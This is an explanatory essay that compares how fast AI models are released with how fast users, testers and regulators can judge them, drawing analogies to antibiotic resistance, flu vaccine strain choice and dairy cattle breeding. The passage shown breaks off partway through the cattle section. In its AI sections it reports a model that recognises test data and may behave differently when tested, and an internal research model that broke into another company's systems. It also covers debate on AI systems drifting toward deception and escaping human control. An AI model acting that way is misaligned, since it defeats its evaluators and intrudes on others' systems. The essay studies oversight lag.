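# When new AI models arrive faster than users, evaluators and regulators can judge the old ones

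## How people select AI models, and why their speed matters

An AI model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT is a program that a company trains on large amounts of data and then offers to the public, through an app or as a component for other companies' software. Once it is released, users adopt it or return to a rival, researchers and safety testers publish what they find out about it, and lawmakers restrict some of its uses. Those choices affect which models spread and which traits developers carry over into the next version, so the process resembles selection in biology. Timing matters in selection, because a breeder who learns which animals were best only after breeding from their grandchildren will make slow progress. AI developers now release new models every month or two, and many of the people who judge models need far longer.

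Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for the Claude app give the dates for Claude Opus, the company's most capable line of models on general sale until June 2026.

| Model | Launch | Days until the next Opus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 73 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 42 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 57 |
| Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 60 |
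| Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | |

In the average gap of 60 days, an outsider could learn quite a lot about test scores. Zapier, which makes automation software, tried Opus 5.5 during early access, so Anthropic could include an outside firm's result in the launch announcement. Within about a week of Opus 5's launch, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that the model had completed 26.2% of the computer tasks in Zapier's test and scored 70% on a coding test from the software company Cursor. Some findings went beyond test scores. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Opus 4.8 could distinguish real usage data from synthetic imitations 79% of the time, against 68% for Opus 4.7. This matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it.

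Nobody could have known about effects that take longer than ten weeks to appear, such as whether students who used Opus 4.6 learned more over a school year or whether the code it wrote in February was still easy to maintain in the fall. Sometimes the model also became unavailable. Anthropic launched Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025 and removed it from the app's model menu 164 days later, too soon for anyone to finish a six-month study in the app.

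### The terms, and a simple ratio

Selection happens when some variants leave more copies or successors than others because of their traits. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI models meet these conditions loosely. They differ from one another, people use some far more than others, and a developer usually builds a new model with much of the data, code and know-how behind the old one. But models resemble their predecessors less reliably than animals resemble their parents. Boudry and Friederich point out that developers borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes redesign a whole system, which makes it less clear which models descend from which.

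A selector is a person or body whose choices affect which models people use, keep, change or withdraw. A successor is a model that a developer releases to replace or improve on its earlier model, and the release interval is the time between the two releases. Response time is how long a selector takes to observe a model, judge it and act on the judgment. For example, a tester who finds a fault in a week but needs two more months to issue the report has a response time of over nine weeks.

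Dividing one quantity by the other gives the number of successors that appear before a selector acts:

successors before action = response time ÷ release interval

The response times in this table are illustrative round numbers: five days for a user, six weeks for a safety tester, eighteen months for a clinical trial and four years for a statute.

| Selector | 4-month interval | 2-month interval | 1-month interval |
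| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User (5 days) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Safety tester (6 weeks) | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Clinical trial (18 months) | 4.5 | 9 | 18 |
| Statute (4 years) | 12 | 24 | 48 |

A value below one is the share of a model's time as the newest that passes before the selector acts. At 0.7, the tester reaches a verdict about eighteen days before the next model arrives. This is an average, and the margin is sometimes smaller. A six-week test of Opus 4.7 that began on launch day would have ended on the day Opus 4.8 came out. For trials and statutes, the value is well above one in every column. Legal scholars have long known about this lag in law, which they call the pacing problem.

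The ratio is crude. It makes selectors look slower than they are when successive models are similar, because a verdict on one then largely holds for the next. It also assumes that people move to each new model, and many don't. The investor Tunguz (2026) found that 84% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models, went to models below the state of the art. Most of that text went to six models that delivered about 77% of the best performance at 2.5% of the price. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software builders watching their costs, so the share among ordinary app users may be quite different. Still, a late verdict on an old model can be useful to people still running it. The lag, meaning how far a selector's information trails the models now in use, can therefore be shorter than a count of successors suggests.

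A selector who wants to change the next model has to act well before its release, because the developer settles the training data and goals earlier. At that point the selector has to rely on early measures, which are results available before the successor is settled, such as a user's thumbs-up or a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models). Early measures are quick, but they may be poor guides to the quality people want. The accuracy of selection is the correlation between the early measure and that quality. Cattle breeders have a formula for gain per year that weighs accuracy against speed, and anyone who judges AI models faces a similar trade-off.

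### How often developers release models

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) has the most useful data on release intervals. It covers 67 flagship text and reasoning models that seven developers released from March 14, 2023 to July 16, 2026, and counts models that a developer launched on the same day as one release.

| Average days between releases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
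| Seven developers together | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Anthropic alone | | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI alone | | 103 | 52 | 35 |

The industry-wide gap between releases, shown in the top row, makes headlines but is the wrong measure for most people choosing a model. It shrinks whenever another company starts releasing models, even if no company has sped up. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) covers a wider set of 223 releases by ten developers and reports an even shorter gap. (A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date.) The industry-wide gap does matter to someone who has to compare everything on the market, but the interval between one developer's releases is more relevant to someone judging a particular model. At Anthropic and OpenAI, that interval fell by roughly two-thirds or more in two years. Anthropic went from about the left-hand column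 of the ratio table to the right-hand one.

Even the figure for a single developer combines different lines of models. Claude is a model family, meaning all the models that one developer sells under one name, and Opus is one line within it. Fable is a more powerful line, while Sonnet and Haiku are cheaper and faster. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for software developers describe a label, new in October, that marks Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as members of the same line. Between November 24, 2025 and November 9, 2026, the two sets of notes show thirteen launch days for Claude models, one every 29 days on average. New Opus models came half as often. Successive Sonnet models came 141, 133 and 90 days apart, and Haiku 5.5 came nearly a year after Haiku 4.5.

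How quickly successors arrive depends on which model is being judged. During an eighteen-month trial of a medical tool built on Opus, about nine successors in the same line would be released. During the same trial of a tool built on Haiku, there would be one or two. Counting cheaper variants as successors to the expensive model beside them makes the pace look faster than it is. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, deals with a related problem. One of its analyses includes only mainline numbered releases. Another smooths the data between record-setting models, because more frequent releases alone can look like faster progress.

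SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) found that two developers were releasing models more frequently and three were not. In Segreto's data, Google's gap between releases had widened in 2026 as of mid-July, and Meta had gone fifteen months without a new frontier language model. Keenable also reports the time between models that take the lead on benchmarks, as a rolling figure over five records. It fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

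Segreto gives a reason to doubt that the gaps will keep halving. He attributes part of the recent drop to developers switching from one big annual model to small updates, which each company can do only once. If he is right, some of the shorter intervals also mean smaller improvements, and a judgment on the last model should carry over to the next one better than the ratio implies. But a small step in version number can still change a trait that safety testers care about. Test recognition changed between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which came out 42 days apart.

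### Developers select first

Outsiders never see most versions of an AI model. During training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal settings, keeping changes that improve its scores. Staff then compare candidate versions on internal tests and decide which to release, when, and to whom.

Several releases in 2026 showed this first round of selection. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 in May, it already had a stronger model, Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026). The company had judged Mythos too disruptive for existing safeguards and had given only a handful of organizations access. Less than three months after that decision, it released a public version with added safeguards, Claude Fable 5 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for more safety testing after finding that the model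 might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Developers therefore have some control over the time between releases and can lengthen it when their own tests give them reason to.

Outsiders can shift usage from one released model to another, and they can influence what the developer builds next. That influence can be fast. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* described Opus 5 as an answer to some of the complaints about Fable 5, which had come out 45 days earlier. Complaints that users can form within days of a launch are more likely to influence the next model than findings that take a year.

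The developer's own selection can also come too late. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would reassess how it develops frontier models, after an internal research model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reported that GPT-6 came with extra safeguards as a result. But the harm came from a model that no outsider had yet had the chance to judge.

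### Breeding or open evolution?

How much late judgment matters depends on what kind of selection this is, which is disputed. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels started the current debate in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that the ecosystem kind reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs. A standard example is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. They worry that current techniques are moving AI from breeding toward open evolution.

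Boudry thinks the move is much further off. He and Friederich had already argued that biologists usually judge domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. AI models pass it easily, since people decide which ones to develop, approve and release, and GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by outcompeting other models in the wild. The two philosophers add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe." Breeders have produced vicious dogs on purpose, and an army could do the same with AI. They also agree that systems copying themselves without human supervision would be dangerous.

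The *PNAS* paper had anticipated some of this. It argues that many different people now copy and modify AI models, so a developer that selects for docility can't stop a downstream platform from selecting for engagement, or a market from rewarding speed over safety. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that this is still breeding, only with many breeders. Medieval crops and dog breeds also came from countless separate decisions. A platform that tunes a model to be addictive is doing what tobacco companies did with cigarettes. That is harmful, but people intended the trait, so it isn't a product of blind evolution. He published a shorter version of this argument in *PNAS* in July.

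Boudry seems to be right about the definition, at least for the commercial models in the release notes above. But his comparison with medieval crops leaves out timing. A farmer saw how the wheat had done before choosing which seed to save, so the judgment came within a single generation and the ratio was one or less. A selector with a ratio of nine is like a farmer who sows many generations of wheat before seeing how the first one did.

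The dispute is also about which traits the breeders select for. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield and coat color, which had little to do with whether people could control them. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that this could erode human control. Boudry offers chess software as a counterexample. Programmers have bred it for strength for decades, and it now far exceeds any human player but is no harder to control. The example shows that ability and disobedience need not go together. It is less reassuring about general-purpose agents, because they work on open-ended tasks with access to other people's computers, while a chess program only has to pick a move.

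Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that as AI systems grow more complex, people, like breeders, will have to judge them "phenotypically," by outward behavior, which limits any search for rare catastrophic failures. By standard statistics, a tester needs about three million consecutive tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that failures happen in fewer than one task in a million, and the tasks have to resemble real use. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that their point is probably true and "not without risk," but notes that breeders judged by outward traits for millennia without knowing genetics.

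### If the breeder judges late

On Boudry's view, people who judge AI models late are breeding them badly but still control the breeding. He relies on developers to retrain a model that behaves deceptively and to select against the behavior in later releases. That works for faults that show up quickly. But if a fault takes eighteen months to detect and successors arrive every two months, about nine more models may carry it before anyone starts to remove it, even if all of them may eventually be fixable. Meanwhile, people attend only to the traits they can judge within days. Boudry is reassured by the variety of breeders, since many people with different tastes are unlikely to push every model toward the same bad trait. Their variety is less reassuring if only the quickest of them influence the next model.

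Müller and his colleagues think the delay is more dangerous, because the fault may grow while the selectors wait. They see a trade-off between how useful a system is and how controllable it is. Usefulness is quick to measure. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Opus 5.5* describes each of the three preceding Opus models in one line, and each line advertises better coding, which anyone can score in an afternoon. Loss of control may take much longer to notice. If the trade-off is real, each release could give up a little more control, and by the time the selectors had judged one model, those in use would be several steps worse. Tests can add to the problem, because a test that catches most bad variants leaves behind the ones it cannot catch, much as an incomplete course of treatment can leave resistant bacteria. The rise in test recognition from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is the sort of change to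 expect if this argument is right. But two models are too few to show a trend, and Anthropic says that the greater awareness did not affect how Opus 4.8 behaved.

The two sides also differ on what to do while the evidence is incomplete. A selector can lower the ratio by judging faster or by getting developers to release more slowly. Müller and colleagues want regulators to act now. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no excuse for putting off measures against grave harm. Boudry objects that delay also harms people. His examples include the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic over blood clots, which the disease caused far more often. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

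In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) object on more practical grounds that regulators can't act on a distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone turns it into things they can measure. They propose checking whether each system can copy itself, pass on changes, generate new variants and reach outside resources such as cloud computers, and whether it faces selection pressure. They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of the instructions, memories, tools and model parts that go into each version. These records would be valuable even if Boudry is right about everything else. If a fault were found in a model after nine newer ones had been released, the records would let people work out which of the nine inherited the faulty component.

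## Antibiotics and influenza vaccines: responding to microbes that evolve faster

Since the 1940s, doctors have had to deal with microbes that evolve faster than medicine can respond. Bacteria adapt to antibiotics, and influenza viruses adapt to the immunity that people gain from infection and vaccination. Researchers have measured the delays in responding to both, and have estimated how many infections and deaths some of those delays caused.

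### How a drug selects resistant bacteria

Resistance to an antibiotic often exists before anyone takes the drug. A bacterium copies its DNA every time it divides, and a few of the copies contain errors. Occasionally an error, or a gene picked up from another bacterium, lets a cell survive a particular antibiotic. The change is of little use to the cell at first and may slow its growth. When a patient takes the antibiotic, most of the sensitive cells die, but the resistant cell keeps dividing and its descendants inherit the resistance.

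Suppose an infection contains a billion sensitive bacteria and 100 resistant ones. During treatment, the sensitive population halves every hour and the resistant population doubles every hour.

| Hours of treatment | Sensitive cells | Resistant cells | Resistant share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 100 | 0.00001% |
| 6 | 15,625,000 | 6,400 | 0.04% |
| 12 | 244,000 | 410,000 | 63% |
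| 18 | 3,800 | 26,000,000 | 99.99% |
| 24 | 60 | 1,700,000,000 | almost 100% |

The ratio of resistant to sensitive cells quadruples every hour, so the resistant strain outnumbers the sensitive one after about 11.6 hours, despite starting ten million times rarer. The infection is also smallest at that point, more than 99.9% below its starting size, and a doctor who judged the drug then would call it a success. Half a day later, the infection is bigger than it was at the start and the drug no longer works. If there had been one resistant cell at the start instead of 100, the resistant strain would have taken just over three hours longer to become the majority.

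In real infections, the immune system often kills the remaining bacteria once a drug has cut their numbers, which is why most courses of antibiotics work. Doctors can also give two drugs at once. If one cell in ten million resists each drug, and the two resistances arise independently, only one in 100 trillion resists both, and an infection of a billion cells probably contains none. Stopping the drug also makes resistance less common, but slowly. If resistant cells double every 63 minutes without the drug and sensitive ones every 60, the resistant strain needs about 20 days to fall from half the population to one in ten million.

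An antibiotic starts selecting for resistant bacteria at once, within hours in this example. The slow parts of medicine are the supply of new drugs and the rules for using old ones, so the common claim that bacteria evolve faster than medicine can keep up is imprecise.

### Why new antibiotics come slowly

*E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, can divide every 20 minutes in rich laboratory broth, though it usually grows more slowly in the body. A new antibiotic typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to approval. At the laboratory rate, over 260,000 bacterial generations would pass in ten years. Nearly all of those generations change nothing that a doctor would notice, so the time between a drug's introduction and the first resistance to it is a more useful measure. The 2019 edition of *Antibiotic Resistance Threats in the United States*, by the US Centers for Disease Control and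 Prevention (CDC), gives dates for both.

| Drug | Introduced | Early resistance reported | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penicillin | 1941 | 1942, *Staphylococcus aureus* | 1 |
| Vancomycin | 1958 | 1988, *Enterococcus faecium* | 30 |
| Methicillin | 1960 | 1960, *Staphylococcus aureus* | under 1 |
| Imipenem | 1985 | 1996, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 11 |
| Daptomycin | 2003 | 2004, *Staphylococcus aureus* | 1 |
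| Ceftazidime-avibactam | 2015 | 2015, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | under 1 |

Chemists had time to develop two successors to vancomycin before resistance to it appeared, but they had a year before resistance to daptomycin appeared. A drug can remain useful after the first report of resistance, which is only an early warning. Doctors still use daptomycin, and penicillin still cures syphilis more than 80 years after its introduction.

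About one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant to antibiotics in 2023, according to the World Health Organization's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). AMR Insights' *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) reports that resistance rose in over 40% of the microbe-drug pairs that WHO tracked from 2018 to 2023. In Europe, health agencies had aimed for a 5% fall in infections with resistant *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium, but these infections rose by an estimated 72% between 2019 and 2025, according to Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026). Infections with resistant *E. coli* rose by more than 16%, against a target of a 10% fall.

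Meanwhile, the supply of possible replacements is shrinking. The number of antibacterial products in clinical development fell from 97 in 2023 to 90 in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics*. Some of these will fail in trials. Fifty of the 90 are traditional antibiotics, and the others include antibodies and viruses that attack bacteria. The medical society ESCMID notes that WHO counts just 15 of the 90 as innovative, and that only five target the most critical resistant bacteria.

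The reasons are largely economic. Drug companies earn most from medicines that many people take for years, whereas a course of antibiotics usually lasts a week or two. Doctors also hold new antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria encounter them as rarely as possible, which is good medicine but removes most of the sales. Cheap older drugs still work for most patients, which keeps prices down. The American company Achaogen won approval for plazomicin, an antibiotic for complicated urinary infections, in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April. England's health service has tried to address the problem by paying a fixed yearly fee for certain antibiotics, regardless of how many doses its doctors prescribe.

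### Outdated breakpoints

Changing the rules for using existing drugs costs much less than developing a new drug, but the rules have also lagged by years. To find out whether an antibiotic will work, a hospital laboratory exposes the patient's bacteria to rising concentrations of the drug and notes the lowest one that stops growth. It then compares that concentration with breakpoints, the cutoffs for classifying the strain as susceptible, intermediate or resistant. Experts revise breakpoints when new kinds of resistance spread, or when patients with supposedly susceptible infections fail to recover.

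In 2010 the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), a US nonprofit, lowered the breakpoints for carbapenems, a class of antibiotics for serious infections. The change applied to the Enterobacterales, a large group of bacteria that includes *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*. If a strain stops growing at 4 micrograms per milliliter of meropenem, a carbapenem, a laboratory would call it susceptible under the old breakpoints and resistant under the new ones. A doctor who reads the same result classified under the old breakpoints might prescribe a drug that is likely to fail.

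Many laboratories had still not made the change by 2019. In *Raising the Bar*, Simner, Rauch and colleagues (2022) surveyed participants in a quality-testing program in June 2019 and received responses from 1,490 laboratories, 1,258 of them in the US. Depending on the drug, 38% to 70% of the US laboratories were using obsolete breakpoints, compared with 18% to 44% of those abroad. The top of the US range comes from two drugs whose breakpoints had changed only that year, so it overstates how far behind laboratories were. But 38% of US laboratories and 20% of foreign ones still used the old meropenem breakpoint nine years after it was revised. More than half of the laboratories that explained why they were behind had no current plans to update.

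The delay built up over several steps. After CLSI published the new carbapenem values, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took two to three years to recognize them. Makers of automated testing machines then had to submit new performance data before they could add the values, which usually takes one to nine years, according to *A Multicenter Comparison of Carbapenem-Nonsusceptible Enterobacterales and Pseudomonas aeruginosa Rates* (Gupta, Yu and colleagues, 2022). Manufacturers had no legal duty to update their machines. A company that updated an old machine also lost its clearance for any pairing of drug and microbe that the FDA didn't recognize, according to *Major updates to FDA-recognized Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute breakpoints* (Humphries and Simner, 2025). Finally, each laboratory had to check the new settings on its own equipment. California hospitals took a median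 of 55 months to adopt the carbapenem values, and 28% of those that answered a 2015–16 survey had not done so.

Many laboratories didn't know their breakpoints were out of date. *Public Health Efforts Can Impact Adoption of Current Susceptibility Breakpoints* (McKinnell, Bhaurla and colleagues, 2019) describes visits by Los Angeles County health officials to 41 hospitals that had reported using old carbapenem breakpoints. Seven had updated by then, and 27 of the other 34 had assumed that their machines were applying current values. Updating required checking 30 to 40 bacterial samples, and the county supplied instructions, help in getting samples and regular phone calls. A year later, 16 of the 34 had finished, and most of the rest blamed workload or short staffing.

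Gupta and colleagues estimated how much resistance had been missed under the old values by applying current breakpoints to about 2.2 million Enterobacterales samples that US facilities had tested between 2016 and 2020. The facilities had reported 98.9% of the samples as susceptible to meropenem and two similar drugs, and the correct figure was 98.4%. Although the difference was only half a percentage point, the facilities had missed 8,973 of the 33,858 samples that were not susceptible, more than a quarter. A measure can be accurate overall and still fail often in the rare cases that matter most. Several of the researchers, including Gupta, work for Becton Dickinson, which sells testing machines, though the arithmetic is easy to check.

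Resistant bacteria that tests miss can also spread to other patients. In *Impact of Delays between Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute and FDA Revisions*, Bartsch, Huang and colleagues (2016) simulated patients moving among the hospitals and nursing homes of Orange County, California. The simulated hospitals screened patients arriving from other facilities for carbapenem-resistant bacteria and took precautions, such as single rooms and gloves, with those who tested positive. The old breakpoint caught 76% of these bacteria and the new one 90%. The model estimated how many more people would become carriers for each length of delay in adopting the new breakpoint.

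| Delay in using the new breakpoint | Additional carriers in the county |
| --- | --- |
| 1 year | 264 |
| 1.5 years | 618 |
| 2.5 years | 1,821 |
| 5 years | 8,498 |

In the model, the harm from a one-year delay was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a 2.5-year delay raised the number of carriers by only 1% to 5%, depending on the type of facility. Doubling the delay from 2.5 to 5 years more than quadrupled the harm, because each carrier a hospital misses can infect others, who infect others in turn. The model probably overstates what a faster update would have achieved in practice, since hospitals that don't screen would gain less from a better breakpoint.

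Evidence on deaths is weaker. *The Practical Problem With Carbapenem Testing and Reporting Accurate Bacterial Susceptibilities* (Redell and Tillotson, 2022) cites a study of patients whose bacteria stopped growing at 2 to 8 micrograms per milliliter of a carbapenem, a range mostly classed as susceptible under the old breakpoints. Within 30 days, 38.9% of these patients had died, compared with 5.6% of patients whose bacteria were susceptible under the new breakpoints. A p-value of 0.04 for such a wide gap implies that the study had very few patients. Sicker people may also pick up more resistant bacteria, which could explain some of the gap. Redell works for a drug company with an interest in the subject. Old breakpoints probably lead to some deaths, but we can't estimate how many from this study.

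Outdated breakpoints, the cutoffs used to classify microbes as susceptible or resistant to a drug, also distort the statistics that health officials rely on. *Uptake of Revised CLSI Breakpoints and Potential Impact among Hospitals* (Nkwata, England and colleagues, 2024) examined 741 US hospitals and found that 75% to 93% had adopted the revised values by 2022, depending on the drug and microbe. The hospitals that had not adopted them reported less resistance. In *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a hospital bacterium, they reported that 10.1% of samples were not susceptible to carbapenems, compared with 14.9% at hospitals using current values. The two groups of hospitals may treat different patients, but a more lenient cutoff would be expected to produce at least some of the difference. A hospital could therefore look safer because its standard was older. AI benchmarks that have become too easy for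 current models can mislead in a similar way, as can laws that use a fixed amount of computing power to decide which models need scrutiny.

The US rules have since tightened. The College of American Pathologists' *Maintaining Current Breakpoints for Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing* announced that laboratories accredited by the college must use current breakpoints from January 1, 2024. In January 2025 the FDA recognized many CLSI breakpoints at once, after differing from CLSI on more than 100 the year before. Laboratories now have three years to adopt a new breakpoint after the FDA publishes it. That is still twice the 1.5 years that Bartsch and colleagues suggest as the longest acceptable delay, and it doesn't include the time the FDA takes. The problem also occurs in India, where Goyal, Gangar and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Outdated Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute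 (CLSI) Breakpoint Implementation*, reexamined results for 9,279 bacterial samples and found that old breakpoints had led to significant misclassification.

### Choosing a flu vaccine before the season

Health agencies expect influenza vaccines to lag behind the virus and plan for it. WHO's advisers meet each February to recommend vaccine strains for the northern hemisphere's next winter. Manufacturers need about six months to produce the doses, mostly by growing the virus in hens' eggs, and clinics want them by early fall. The advisers therefore have to choose viruses that will resemble those circulating eight to twelve months later.

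They look at which variants are spreading and at whether antibodies against one variant block another. They also use forecasts. In *A predictive fitness model for influenza* (2014), Łuksza and Lässig proposed a method that starts with each variant's current share. It then projects growth or decline from the variant's mutations, favoring those that help it escape existing immunity and penalizing those likely to damage the virus. The arithmetic resembles the antibiotic example:

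later odds = current odds × (weekly growth factor)^weeks

Here, a variant's odds are its share divided by the share of everything else. Suppose a variant makes up 2% of samples in mid-February. If its odds grow by 10% a week, it will account for about 36% of cases in mid-October, 35 weeks later. If they grow by 15% a week, it will account for about 73%. A small error in the growth rate can therefore change the forecast from a minority of cases to a large majority. This kind of forecast cannot predict the rise of a variant that nobody has sampled yet, because its starting share is zero.

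That is roughly what happened in the 2025–26 season. For H3N2, one of the two influenza A subtypes that circulate every year, WHO's advisers chose viruses from a group called subclade J.2, which laboratories had isolated in 2023. CDC first identified subclade K, a descendant of J.2, in June 2025. *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* reports that subclade K had at least seven mutations beyond those of its immediate parent group. In laboratory tests, antibodies from ferrets exposed to the vaccine strains reacted poorly to it. Subclade K soon became dominant, making up 94% of the H3N2 viruses that European laboratories analyzed, according to *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* (Lucaccioni, Marques and colleagues, 2026). For the US, *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza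 Vaccine Effectiveness* (Maloney, Reeves and colleagues) gives two figures for that share, 83% and 93%.

Waiting until June would have revealed subclade K but might not have produced a better vaccine in time. With six months for production, a vaccine chosen in June would have been ready in December. In Beijing, flu activity began in September and peaked in early December, according to *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K, Beijing, China*. Even a perfectly matched vaccine would have arrived there after many people had already been ill.

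### How well the mismatched vaccine worked

Researchers estimated the vaccine's effectiveness by testing patients with respiratory illness for influenza and comparing vaccination rates between those who tested positive and those who tested negative. An effectiveness of 30% means that vaccinated patients had 30% lower odds of testing positive than unvaccinated patients, after adjustment for factors such as age and date. The Canadian figure below comes from CIDRAP's *Estimated effectiveness of this season’s flu vaccine against medically attended illness*.

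| Place and age group | What the vaccine protected against | Effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, under 18 | Outpatient visits for influenza | 38–41% |
| US, under 18 | Hospitalization for influenza | 41% |
| US, adults | Outpatient visits for influenza | 22–34% |
| US, adults | Hospitalization for influenza | 30% |
| England in the fall, under 18 | Emergency visits and hospitalization | 72–75% |
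| England in the fall, adults | Emergency visits and hospitalization | 32–39% |
| Europe, all ages | Influenza A | 25–45% |
| Europe, all ages | Subclade K | 38–50% |
| Canada, ages 1 and up | Subclade K | 37% |
| Beijing, outpatients | Any influenza | 23.5% |

These estimates are interim and depend heavily on the adjustments. Among US adults hospitalized with respiratory illness, 37% of those with influenza and 40% of those without it had been vaccinated. These shares alone imply an effectiveness of about 12%, but the adjusted estimate is 30%. England's high figures for children come from early in the season, soon after vaccination, when protection tends to be strongest. A few European and US estimates were close to zero, mostly where samples were small.

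Still, the vaccine did better than the ferret tests suggested. Lucaccioni and colleagues judged its effectiveness similar to that in other seasons, while Maloney and colleagues found it lower than in recent US ones. The most surprising results are for H1N1, the other influenza A subtype. Although the H1N1 viruses circulating in the US resembled the vaccine strain, effectiveness against H1N1 in Europe was only 25% to 35% at most study sites, no better than against subclade K. Canada's estimates were 31% against H1N1 and 37% against subclade K. How far the virus had evolved from the vaccine strain was a poor guide to how well the vaccine worked, perhaps because people's earlier infections and vaccinations also matter.

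A partly effective vaccine can prevent a lot of illness when many people get it. About 47% of US adults had received the influenza vaccine by late February 2026. If it cut their risk of hospitalization by 30%, total hospitalizations would have been about 14% lower than with no vaccine (0.47 × 0.30). CDC estimated at least 380,000 influenza hospitalizations between October 2025 and May 2026, according to IZ Summit Partners' *Immunize Weekly Summary* (2026). On that rough basis, the vaccine prevented about 60,000 more. This calculation ignores differences between age groups and any reduction in spread, but the result is similar to an official estimate for 2022–23, when the vaccine was also about 30% effective and prevented an estimated 71,000 hospitalizations and 4,300 deaths.

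Vaccinating more people can prevent as many hospitalizations as improving the vaccine's match. By the same multiplication, raising effectiveness from 30% to 45% with coverage at 47% would cut hospitalizations by about 21%, and so would vaccinating 70% of people with a vaccine that is 30% effective. Health agencies can work on coverage right away, while a better match depends on faster manufacturing or better forecasts.

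### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Bacteria and viruses mutate by chance, and the mutations that spread are those that happen to defeat the drug or escape immunity. AI developers work toward goals, one of which is to satisfy the people who judge their models. A developer can study a published benchmark or a draft law and train the next model to do well on it, so the model may be adapted to a test before anyone has run it. Bacteria can't adapt to a drug in advance of exposure. But because developers want to pass, a well-designed test can also make models better, whereas publishing a stricter breakpoint for resistance doesn't make bacteria less dangerous.

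Developers can also delay a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. WHO can't delay the flu season, so a flu vaccine's lag behind the virus can shrink only if people forecast better or manufacture faster.

An infection contains a billion cells, a few of them resistant by chance, and treatment turns those few into the majority. Copies of a released AI model, by contrast, are normally identical, so they share any fault, and it reaches every user on launch day without having to spread. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw every copy at once. Models that anyone can download are more like microbes, since the developer can't recall the copies that other people have saved.

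Developing a new antibiotic takes 10 to 15 years because chemists have to find a molecule that kills bacteria without harming people, and trials then have to confirm that it does. An evaluator of an AI model starts with a finished product, so that timeline is a poor guide to how long evaluation has to take. Updating breakpoints is a closer parallel, because laboratories already had the measurements and only needed to interpret them by a newer standard. Most of the delay came from organizations waiting for one another and from laboratories assuming that somebody else had already made the update.

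## Dairy cattle: trading certainty for speed

Unlike doctors, who can't slow down bacteria, dairy breeders control the pace of the evolution they are trying to direct. They choose which animals become parents and at what age, so they can either wait for good information about an animal or breed from it earlier, based on a prediction. Until 2009, American breeders mostly waited, and a bull was typically over six years old when his sons were born. Since then, they have used DNA tests to choose bulls that don't yet have daughters producing milk. Records on millions of cows allow a comparison of the two methods.

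### Waiting for the daughters

Bulls give no milk, so breeders used to judge them by progeny tests. A breeding company sent a young bull's semen to many farms and later compared his daughters' milk with that of other cows. Hoard's Dairyman's *Generation intervals in the age of genomics* gives the timetable for these tests.

| Years after the bull's birth | Stage |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The bull matures and the company collects semen |
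| 2 | His test daughters are born |
| 4 | The daughters calve and start giving milk |
| 5 | Enough daughters have milk records to judge him |
| 6 | If he did well, his first sons from planned matings are born |

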